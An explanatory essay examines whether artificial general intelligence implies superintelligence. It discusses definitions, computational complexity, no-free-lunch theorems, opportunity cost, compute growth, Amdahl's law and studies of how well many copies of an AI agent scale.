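# Does artificial general intelligence imply superintelligence? Opportunity cost, computational complexity and the limits of self-improvement

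## What are AGI and superintelligence, and how could one imply the other?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than one job such as playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is a system far more capable than people across that same range. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build AGI, and many people inside and outside them expect superintelligence to follow soon after. Others doubt it, because computing power stays scarce however good the software is, and because some problems seem too hard for any computer. The disagreement is partly about how the world works and partly about what the two terms mean.

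### Where the bars stand

Definitions of AGI vary considerably. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes, among others, Gubrud's 1997 definition, systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", and OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had tied the term to $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's definition is already partway to superintelligence because it requires systems to outperform humans at most such work.

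*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a lower bar for AGI: performance at the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. The ASI has to beat them reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts get only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited tools they could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

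The standard for ASI is much higher than the standard for AGI. If the group has 20,000 members, the ASI must outdo 200,000 years of expert work in about a year. It also needs expertise that adding more median-level people does not provide, since a thousand people who know no number theory are not equivalent to a number theorist. A system that matches experts in every field but does not surpass them falls between the two standards. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses a scale from "weak" AGI, at average human level, through "partial" AGI, at expert level on most tasks, to a superintelligence capable of feats that no collection of humans could perform.

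Keith Adams, who was at Facebook's AI laboratory FAIR when it started, thinks the vocabulary is too loose to argue with. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) writes that "intelligence" matches no concept in mathematics or computer science that would let anyone prove theorems about it or compute its limits. That is a little too strong, because theorists have proved which agent maximises the Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as formal background. The score defines intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighing more. But nobody can compute it, so it can't be used to rank real systems. In practice we have to rely on the comparison with groups of people, which is also a thought experiment, because nobody is going to set 20,000 experts to work on one problem for a decade to compare them with an AI system.

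A system could be superintelligent in more than one way. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence, which are described in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. The three forms differ in what they can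 do directly, but Bostrom thought that any of them could eventually produce the others and so achieve whatever they could.

### Three readings of "imply"

The claim that AGI implies superintelligence may be *definitional*, meaning that an AGI already is a superintelligence. This is false under the thresholds above, because a median person does not outperform a research field. Only the converse is true, since a superintelligent machine must by definition have general intelligence, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out.

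The unevenness of machine abilities still gives the definitional claim some support. Language models can already take in several books in seconds, yet they fail at things most people find easy. A system becomes an AGI only when its weaker abilities have caught up with the median person, and by then its stronger ones will be well past that level. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start. But superintelligence requires superhuman ability on virtually all tasks, and even a superhuman ability can have weaknesses. In 2023, seven years after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably defeat the best Go programs by steering them into unusual positions.

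The claim may instead be *causal*: AGI would lead to superintelligence through some process. Genewein and colleagues describe four such processes, which could run at the same time. Developers could keep scaling up models and data, or find a better basic method than today's; large groups of AGIs could achieve together what none could alone; and AI systems could take over the research that improves AI. Each process can run short of resources such as money, energy, training data or ideas that are still easy to find. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* offers an argument for the causal reading that does not depend on the details of any process. It says that anyone who thinks AGI is possible but superintelligence is not must suppose that machine intelligence happens to have its ceiling at about the human level. That would be an odd coincidence, and Genewein and colleagues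 also think a plateau there is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems. But the argument supports only the possibility of superintelligence. It gives no reason to think that an AGI would lead to superintelligence at a price anyone would pay.

Or the claim may be *dated*, meaning that AGI makes superintelligence likely within a stated time. People often confuse the time from AGI to superintelligence with the date superintelligence will arrive. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. He also asked how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and only that interval bears on what AGI implies. If AGI does lead to superintelligence but takes sixty years, the causal claim holds and a dated claim with a shorter limit fails. Genewein and colleagues decline to give an interval. They say that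 nobody can reliably forecast how fast AI will improve or where it will stop, and that continued acceleration over the next years "cannot be ruled out".

### The dispute in outline

The case for a causal link goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the first would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good's argument starts from a machine that is already ahead of everyone, so it does not cover an AGI at median level, because most people could not improve an AI system. Later versions of the argument fill this gap with the advantages of software. The owners of a trained system can copy it along with everything it has learned, run it faster on better chips,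 and pool what the copies learn. All of this gets cheaper as effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms) grows. More recently, Tom Davidson and colleagues, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, have worked out scenarios of this kind. The essayist Gwern defends the same side against the objection from computational complexity. He argues that the complexity theorems hold only under conditions that real tasks often do not meet, and that even where they apply, machines could differ greatly from people in what they can solve.

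The case against AGI implying superintelligence rests on the scarcity of computing time and the difficulty of some problems. Computing time used for one task is unavailable for others, so a system that could do any task still couldn't do them all at once, and its owners would have to choose. Some problems also require so much more computation as they get larger that extra speed barely helps. Adams gives this difficulty the most weight, and argues that hard problems limit an artificial mind just as they limit ours. Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute, in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, points to bottlenecks outside the computer. A drug that an AGI discovers still has to pass clinical trials and go into production, and much of the know-how for such steps isn't written down. He adds that AGI would have to outperform people using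 AGI before it made them unnecessary. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions behind self-improvement, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal technology", with effects on the scale of the internet.

Adams and Gwern disagree on a fairly narrow point. Both accept that some problems are hard for any machine. But these problems are hard for people too, so the shared limit would keep machines near the human level only if people were already close to it on the tasks that matter.

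### What "hard" means

Computational complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with the size of the problem. The *size*, usually written *n*, is the length of the input, such as the number of names in a list or stops on a delivery round. A program can check a list for duplicates by comparing every pair of names, which takes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 names. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. Growth by a fixed power of *n* like this is *polynomial*. Growth is *exponential* when the work is a constant raised to the power *n*, as when a program tries every combination of *n* switches. Each additional switch then doubles the work. At *n* = 10, *n*² is 100 steps and 2ⁿ is 1,024. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 steps and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a machine performing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

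*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and it includes the duplicate check. *NP* is the class of problems whose yes answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a candidate group by looking at only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are the same, and it was still open when Fortnow wrote in December 2026. He believes that they differ and expects no proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine.

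A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all of NP. The standard example is *3-SAT*. The input is a list of conditions, each on three true-or-false variables, and the question is whether all of them can hold together. Suppose a host has two conditions for a dinner: Ann comes or Ben comes or Cleo stays away; Ann stays away or Ben stays away or Cleo comes. Inviting Ann alone satisfies both. With three guests there are only eight possible guest lists to try, but with 100 guests there are about 10³⁰. (The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast the time for 3-SAT must grow, is stronger than the claim that P and NP differ.)

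The *travelling-salesman problem* is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Ten places allow 181,440 different tours, and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. The problem is NP-hard, yet researchers found the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, using the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

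They could do so because NP-hardness concerns the *worst case*, meaning the hardest input of a given size. The *average case* concerns inputs typical of some distribution. Finding a name in an unsorted list of 1,000 takes 1,000 looks at worst and about 500 on average. For NP-hard problems the difference can be far greater, and the 24,978 points on the map of Sweden are not the hardest possible arrangement. *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer about the limits of AI, since NP-hardness only rules out a fast method that works on every possible input (and only if P and NP differ). This goes too far, because modern cryptography depends on problems that appear to be hard for typical inputs too, and a code that nobody can break is a practical limit. But the point about worst cases is a fair reply to anyone who moves straight from "NP-hard" to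 "impossible for an AI".

### Neither all-knowing nor optimal

The definition of superintelligence does not require perfect answers. Genewein and colleagues write that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that it would still be limited by the speed of light, the pace of physical experiments, gaps in what anyone can observe, questions that no algorithm can settle, and the complexity classes above. They use a separate term, Universal AI, for the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. No computer can run that agent, and every ASI falls short of it.

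The Swedish tour shows that a good answer can be available long before anyone proves it is the best. Keld Helsgaun found his route on 18 March 2003. By June the researchers had established that no other route could be shorter by more than 69 units in 855,597, less than a hundredth of one percent. They needed until May 2004 to prove that no shorter route existed. A delivery company could have used the route on the first day. A superintelligence has to do better than groups of experts, who mostly work with answers that nobody has proved optimal, and it can do that without solving any NP-hard problem in the worst case. On this map, however, it could not find a shorter route than Helsgaun's and could only find the same one sooner, so the phrase "virtually all tasks" has to be read as allowing exceptions like this.

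## What does a general system give up on each task?

Since computing time is scarce, every task a system takes on has an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best other use of that time. Several critics of superintelligence go further and argue that a system that has to do everything must do each task worse than a system built for that task alone. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, for many years chief AI scientist at Meta, make the fullest case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that if a system spreads a fixed supply of energy over more and more tasks, each task's share shrinks towards zero, and a system that spends the same energy on a few tasks will do better on those. They see the same pattern in nature, where a species that can live in many habitats is never ideally suited to any one of them.

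This case combines claims about how good a broad system can be at each task, how much thinking a decision is worth, and who should do which work. These claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the others. Goldfeder and colleagues, who are not sceptical about superhuman machines, want developers to aim for AI that can quickly learn to beat people at any task people can do. They think specialisation is the way to get it.

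### Does generality cost performance?

Each task's share shrinks to zero only if the system divides its energy equally. A budget can cover an endless list of tasks if the first gets half of it, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. Superintelligence also only requires covering virtually all of the tasks that people work on, not an endless list. And many tasks share skills, so a system that has learned to read can use that skill for both contracts and medical notes. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but point out that unrelated ones can cause *negative transfer*, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because both need its limited capacity or require opposite changes to its settings.

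For a mathematical basis, they use the no-free-lunch theorems. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied programs that search a finite set of options for the best one, trying them one at a time without repeats. A problem is any assignment of values to the options. They proved that all such programs perform equally well on average over all possible problems. In symbols, the sum Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) over all problems *f* is the same for every program *a*, where *m* is the number of options tried and *d* is the list of values found.

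An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or doesn't, so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the middle box first, and another opens the left box first. In the four arrangements with a coin in the middle box, the first searcher always finds a coin on the first try, and the second does so in two. In the other four, the first searcher never finds one on the first try, and the second again does so in two. Each searcher succeeds on the first try in four of the eight arrangements. A method loses on some problems whatever it gains on others, so a program that picks at random does as well, averaged over all the problems, as the most sophisticated one.

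The theorem depends on counting every possible problem equally. Nearly all possible problems are noise, in which the options already tried give no clue about the others. In the real world, tomorrow's weather resembles today's and similar molecules tend to behave similarly, so a system can use what it has seen to predict what it hasn't. Wolpert and Macready themselves wrote that nobody who solves problems in practice faces a uniform distribution of problems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption "misguided" for real situations, and the explainer *What are the no free lunch theorems* adds that an AGI has to perform well in only one universe.

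Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that knowing real problems have some structure doesn't help in choosing a method, because the method has to match the particular structure they have. A preference for simple explanations may be a match that works very broadly. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that if simpler problems are more likely, some methods do well on all structured problems without favouring any particular kind, though a computer can only approach these methods in the limit. Wolpert replies that such results just assume a different distribution of problems. That is true, but the success of science supports this assumption, and a general system needs no stronger guarantee than scientists have.

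*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives a version of the theorem that involves no averaging. In this version, every learner has tasks on which it fails and some other learner succeeds. This rules out a machine that is best at every conceivable task. But people are learners too, so each person also has such tasks, and a machine could be better than people at everything people do without contradicting the theorem.

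The Legg–Hutter score measures generality without counting all problems equally. The score of an agent π is the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ). V is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. In 2000, Marcus Hutter defined the agent with the highest possible score, called AIXI or Universal AI. At each step, it considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, weights them by simplicity in the same way, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

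Even AIXI loses to specialists on particular tasks. Suppose a game has two doors, and the prize is behind the right-hand door in every round. A program that always opens the right-hand door wins every round. AIXI doesn't know at the start where the prize is, so it may open the wrong door before it learns. If the prize is always behind the left-hand door instead, the simple program never wins, while AIXI soon wins nearly every round. AIXI gives up the time it takes to find out which game it is playing, which is a small loss unless the first mistake is fatal. No system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment, and Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Legg–Hutter definition for that reason. But this shows only that the maximum is out of reach, and a superintelligence doesn't need to reach it.

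### Trade-offs in brains and machines

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, gives a different reason for thinking that a general system does worse at individual tasks. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at most other things. Machines already exceed people on some dimensions, such as arithmetic and memory. But Kelly argues that engineers always have to trade one quality against another, so a mind that does everything would be adequate at many jobs and excellent at none. He notes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He also asks what evidence there is that people aren't already at the maximum of intelligence.

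The neuroscientist Erik Hoel extended this in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, first published in 2017. He asks the reader to imagine an organism fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. One can define such an organism but not build it, and Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence. He has since added that he did not foresee how well single AI systems would do across many tasks. He expects human-level general AI in his lifetime but still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

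A reader of Hoel's essay replied that the no-free-lunch theorems haven't stopped people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a boundary at which every gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but if people are well inside it, a better design could improve on them in every respect at once. Kelly and Hoel give no evidence that people are near the boundary, and in chess, at least, they are not. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that it isn't very hard to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever.

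The blogger Kaura, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, argues that the limits of human thought come mostly from biology. A bigger brain needs more energy, gives off more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller and more densely packed neurons might process information better, but ours are already close to the size at which they begin to fire at random. A computer also needs energy and gives off heat, but its builders can supply far more power and cooling than a body can. It could also switch between ways of thinking that interfere with each other, whereas a person whose good memory hampered their creativity could do little about it.

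Kaura also points out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which would be surprising if abilities mostly came at each other's expense. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could differ in overall mental resources and still face trade-offs in how they use them. Rich households, for example, tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, even though each household has to divide its money between the two. The biological explanation is more convincing, though chips also have limits, including heat and the time signals take to travel. Kaura therefore gives good reason to doubt that machines must have the same limits as people, but doesn't show what the limits of machines would be.

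### General models against specialists

AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the standard example of what specialisation can do. Goldfeder and colleagues credit its success to training data and a design made for that one problem, and expect that an AI that also folded laundry would be worse at predicting protein shapes. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims instead that the leading general models are the best AI systems at almost everything AI does well, with a few exceptions such as Go. It argues that this is because whenever someone builds a better specialised system, the next general model incorporates the innovation. The essay gives no measurements to support these claims.

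Mathematics comes closer to allowing a direct comparison. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems after people had translated them into a formal language. In 2025, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of six from the ordinary text and within the contestants' time limit. This version had received additional training on mathematical solutions and benefited from another year of progress, so the result doesn't prove that a general system gives up nothing on the task. A fair test would give a specialised and a general system the same amount of computing power in the same year. But the Gemini result is evidence against the idea that a general model must perform worse than specialised ones.

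A general system can also contain specialists or use them. Many large models already send each input to a few specialised parts of the network, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general system might match a protein specialist if it developed similar specialisation internally. It could also run AlphaFold, as biologists do. Its only extra work would then be recognising the protein problem and passing it on.

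### How much thinking is a decision worth?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised. They say a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that with finite time and attention people manage only a tiny fraction of possible problems. AI has similar limits. In a post that *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* quotes and disputes, the policy researcher Seb Krier objects to picturing AGI as a single genius, because models cost money to run and can take in only so much text at once.

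The economist Herbert Simon studied how this affects human decisions. In the 1950s he introduced the word *satisficing* for choosing the first option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $300,000. They don't need to know what every possible buyer would pay, and if no such offer comes they can accept less. The delivery company that used Helsgaun's tour of Sweden on the day he found it would have been satisficing too.

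Satisficing does not specify how good an option must be to be accepted. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald addressed this in 1991 with the *value of computation*, the expected improvement in the decision from thinking further minus the loss from using time and resources to do it. A calculation that could not change the decision isn't worth doing, however little time it takes.

Suppose a driver has a usable route, and a computer can look for a better one while the van waits, at a cost of $1 a minute. The first minute of search saves $8 of fuel on average, and each later minute saves half as much as the one before. The driver should leave after three minutes, with a net gain of $11, because a fourth minute only breaks even and a fifth loses money. If a faster computer does each of these rounds of search for 10 cents, seven rounds are worthwhile and the net gain rises to about $15.18. Even free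 computation could not raise the gain above $16, because the savings from all rounds never add up to more than that. The benefit of cheaper computation is therefore limited by how much the task can be improved.

In practice nobody knows these savings in advance, and estimating them also takes time. Russell and Devika Subramanian therefore proposed in 1995 to judge the whole program rather than each decision. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. They illustrated this with an automated mail sorter. Suppose a letter passes the scanner every second. A program that reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds for each is too slow, so one that reads 95% correctly in half a second is better. On a machine four times as fast, the more accurate program takes only half a second and becomes the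 better choice.

AIXI is a theoretical agent for which thinking takes no time. Every real system falls short of that, by an amount that depends on its hardware. Bounded optimality therefore describes the best use of a given machine and doesn't limit what a better machine could do.

### What work would be left for people?

If thinking always has a price, it may make sense for a system to leave some work to others even when it does that work better. Economists call the reason *comparative advantage*, a principle usually credited to David Ricardo's work of 1817. Suppose a system and a person can both write proofs and reports, at these rates:

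| | Proofs per hour | Reports per hour | What one report costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 10 | 20 | 1/2 of a proof |
| Person | 0.1 | 2 | 1/20 of a proof |

The system is 100 times as fast as the person at proofs and ten times as fast at reports. Suppose each works for ten hours, and together they need 20 reports. If the system writes the reports, it spends one hour on them and produces 90 proofs in the other nine. The person adds one proof, for a total of 91. If the person spends the ten hours writing the reports instead, the system produces 100 proofs. The total is higher because the person gives up only a twentieth of a proof for each report, while the system gives up half a proof. Both sides gain if a report trades for anything between those two amounts.

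This shows that there is something useful for the person to do, but not that it pays enough to live on. If a firm can rent as much of the system's time as it wants for $100 an hour, a report from the system costs $5. No firm will pay a person more than that for a report, so the person can earn at most $10 an hour. If the rent falls to $1, the most the person can earn is 10 cents an hour. The principle still holds, because reports are the person's best option and proofs would bring in only a cent an hour, but 10 cents an hour isn't enough to buy food.

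The rent for computing could fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold cut each year, computing that rents for $100 today would rent for about $1.56 in three years, and the most the person could earn would fall from $10 an hour to 16 cents. The rent could also stay high if companies have such valuable uses for computing time that they keep bidding up the price, or if useful work comes to need much larger models. Human wages would then depend on how scarce computing remains.

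The calculation also assumes that handing over the work takes no time. The system needs three minutes to write a report, so if explaining the task to a person and checking the result takes it longer than that, it saves time by writing the report itself. Frey makes a different case for human work in Arab News. He expects people and machines to have different blind spots, so that they do better together than either does alone. But this requires people to notice things the system misses, and they would rarely be able to if it exceeded large groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

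### Dividing capacity and increasing it

If the system in the table gets ten times as much computing power, it can write 100 proofs or 200 reports an hour, ten times as many as before. The opportunity cost of a report is still half a proof. Having to choose between tasks is therefore no evidence that a system is close to human level. A group of 20,000 experts also has to choose, since they can't work on two problems at the same time. The definition of superintelligence compares the machine with such a group on one problem at a time, so it doesn't require the machine to do everything at once.

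*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that the economic view of AGI is mistaken from the start. People need markets and contracts because they can't merge their minds. AI systems could pool what they learn and act as one, so they would have no more need to trade than the two halves of a brain. Some commenters object that even a single model has to be given the right information for each job, and that the space for this information fills up. One writes that the leading models may be the best at nearly everything, but not simultaneously. This is a good objection to the idea that a unified mind escapes opportunity cost, because even without markets it would still have to divide scarce resources among its tasks.

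Opportunity cost would hold AI near the human level only if the total supply of computing stopped growing, or if further gains required too many resources. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern criticises sceptics who assume that resources are fixed. They would be fixed for a program confined to one computer, but humans have already used their intelligence to gain control over much of the energy in the biosphere, and the largest technology companies run millions of processors. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is currently growing about tenfold a year, a figure they round down from the product of yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms. Owners can use the increase to run more copies of a system or to give each copy longer to think.

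Companies can also use their computing power for something else. If a company earns more from routine customer service than from research, it will use its computers for customer service. A superintelligence that cost more to run than its answers were worth would go unused. AI developers face the same choice when they divide their computers between running models and experimenting with new ones. Scarce computing power can therefore delay superintelligence, or leave it unused, even where it is technically possible.

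The length of the delay would depend on the resources each further improvement requires. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that steady gains in capability require exponentially more effective compute. If each step required ten times as much effective compute as the one before, a tenfold yearly increase in supply would allow one step a year. If the supply only doubled each year, each step would take a little over three years.

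## Would many fast copies of a human-level system be enough?

Suppose a company builds an AGI at the level of a median person and never makes it smarter. The company could still use a growing supply of computing power to run more copies or run each copy faster. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first ones. They find it hard to argue that this would not be the step from AGI to superintelligence, even though no single system would exceed human level. It would be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, with speed added. For this to work, the copies have to be affordable and each additional copy has to contribute something.

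### What software can do that people can't

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, and say that all six grow as computers become more powerful:

| Advantage | What it means | What more computing power changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | A system can read and write much faster than a person | Even faster reading and writing |
| Thinking speed | The owner can speed up one line of reasoning or run many side by side | More steps per second, more lines at once |
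| Memory | A system can hold and recall far more text than a person | A larger working memory |
| Moving between computers | A system does not depend on any one machine | Better machines to move to |
| Exact copying | A copy knows everything the original has learned | More copies running at once |
| Shared learning | Copies can exchange recorded experience, or average the changes that learning makes to their settings | More experience to gather and exchange |

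More chips don't improve the ability to move and copy a system, because copying a file is already easy, but they let the owner run more copies. Biological minds may also have advantages. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can exchange so little information, and that a machine without this limit might never need to form them. They consider it unclear how far training on human writing makes up for that.

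### How many copies could there be?

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to 11.25. The hardware trend goes back six decades, but the other two go back only about one. Ten more years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. For every AI system that can run today, more than one per person on Earth could then run.

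Genewein and colleagues think the hardware trend is perhaps the least uncertain. Spending growth is the least likely to last, since ten more years of it would multiply spending by about 9,500. An industry that now spends $100 billion a year would have to spend more than $900 trillion, several times the world's annual output. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost just under $1,000.

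Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Genewein and colleagues cite one of about six times a year, which would raise total growth to 22.5 times a year and make the ten-year total about 1,000 times larger. Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster still since 2023, by 5 to 10 times a year in one estimate and 13 times in another. But competition between sellers explains part of that, and a few years of fast decline are weak evidence about a decade. The millionfold figure is safer to use, and it would still allow an owner who can afford a single AGI to run a million of them ten years later for the same money.

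These calculations assume that the system stays the same. More advanced systems might need much more computing, and much useful work might come to depend on them. In cyber-defence, for example, an old model is of little use against attackers who have a new one, and both sides run more AI as prices fall. If the first AGI needed 1,000 times as much computing as a current system, a millionfold gain would be enough to run 1,000 AGIs in place of each current system. Companies might also use much of the new computing power for AI research or simulations, leaving less for running copies.

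### Jobs that don't divide

A thousand copies rarely finish a job a thousand times as fast as one, because some steps have to wait for others. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out this limit in 1967. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *N* copies divide the rest evenly, they finish the job 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times as fast as one copy would.

If a job would take one worker 100 days, and five days (5%) of that work must happen in sequence, ten copies of the worker would finish in 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times as fast. A hundred copies would need 5.95 days (16.8 times as fast), and a thousand would need 5.095 days (19.6 times as fast). Adding copies doesn't shorten the five days of sequential work, so the job can never be done more than 20 times as fast.

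Large groups of people are already close to this limit, so adding more workers gains little. Suppose a project would take one expert 100 years, and the same 5% of the work must be done in sequence. A group of 20,000 experts would finish in five years and two days. A million copies working at human speed would finish less than two days sooner. To meet the definition of superintelligence, they would need to finish in perhaps a tenth of the group's time, which adding copies can't achieve here. Copies that each think ten times as fast would finish in six months.

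But that assumes all five years are spent thinking. If three of them are a clinical trial, the fast copies still need about three years and two months. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace every experiment. Building things also takes time. Better simulations could shorten some of the waiting, though large simulations are slow too.

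### What does one more copy add?

Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a system gets 20% of questions wrong. If its copies made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among 11 of them would be wrong only about 1.2% of the time, but if they all failed on the same questions, the vote would still be wrong 20% of the time, however many copies voted. Real copies fall between these extremes, because models choose their words partly at random and owners can give each copy different instructions. Human groups benefit from members with different training, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether copies of one model could benefit in the same way.

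Shared mistakes matter less when a computer can check every attempt, because the owner can run many copies and keep the best result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this with *agents*, AI models that work on a task in many steps and use tools. The 12 tasks included speeding up code for graphics chips, putting mathematics into a form a computer can check, and exploiting flaws in a web browser. Each agent was a copy of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and had 12 hours. In runs with 100 agents, the agents worked either alone or in ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum. On four tasks, the researchers also tried a single team of 100.

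The ten small teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single large team, the small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. On each of those tasks, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* independent attempts averages roughly μ + σ√(2 ln *N*). The formula slightly overestimates this average, but it shows how slowly the best score rises with *N*. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the exact average is about 75 for the best of 100 attempts, 89 for the best of 10,000 and 99 for the best of a million. A single large team makes only one attempt, so it gains nothing from picking the best.

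Sharing notes helps differently, by raising the average score. On one task, a lone agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten lone agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. Extra time hardly helped a lone agent, which averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Running that agent twice as fast would therefore have gained almost nothing, which counts against the idea that speed alone will produce superintelligence. A better model can also help more than extra copies. At equal cost, teams of the small model beat OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6-sol on only four of the eight tasks where the researchers could compare them.

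Other studies find similarly slow growth. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems with budgets of 100,000 to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When one batch of independent attempts is ten times as large as another, the odds are ten to one that it contains the better answer, which equals a 400-point lead on a chess-style rating. Agents that built on their earlier work kept improving, but their gains eventually grew no faster than the logarithm of the budget. *AIRA_2* (2026), which studied agents that do AI research, fits its results with a formula based on the product of two logarithms, one of the number of agents and one of the time they have.

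### The cost of working together

Teams also have to use some of their computation to communicate. If each of 30 agents reads the messages of the other 29, one round takes 870 readings, and with 1,000 agents it takes 999,000. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured this overhead for 30 agents running a small model, and adjusted the team size for duplicated work to get a number of "effective" agents. On one set of questions, debate used 12 times as many input tokens per effective agent as letting agents correct their own answers, and on another it used 46 times as many.

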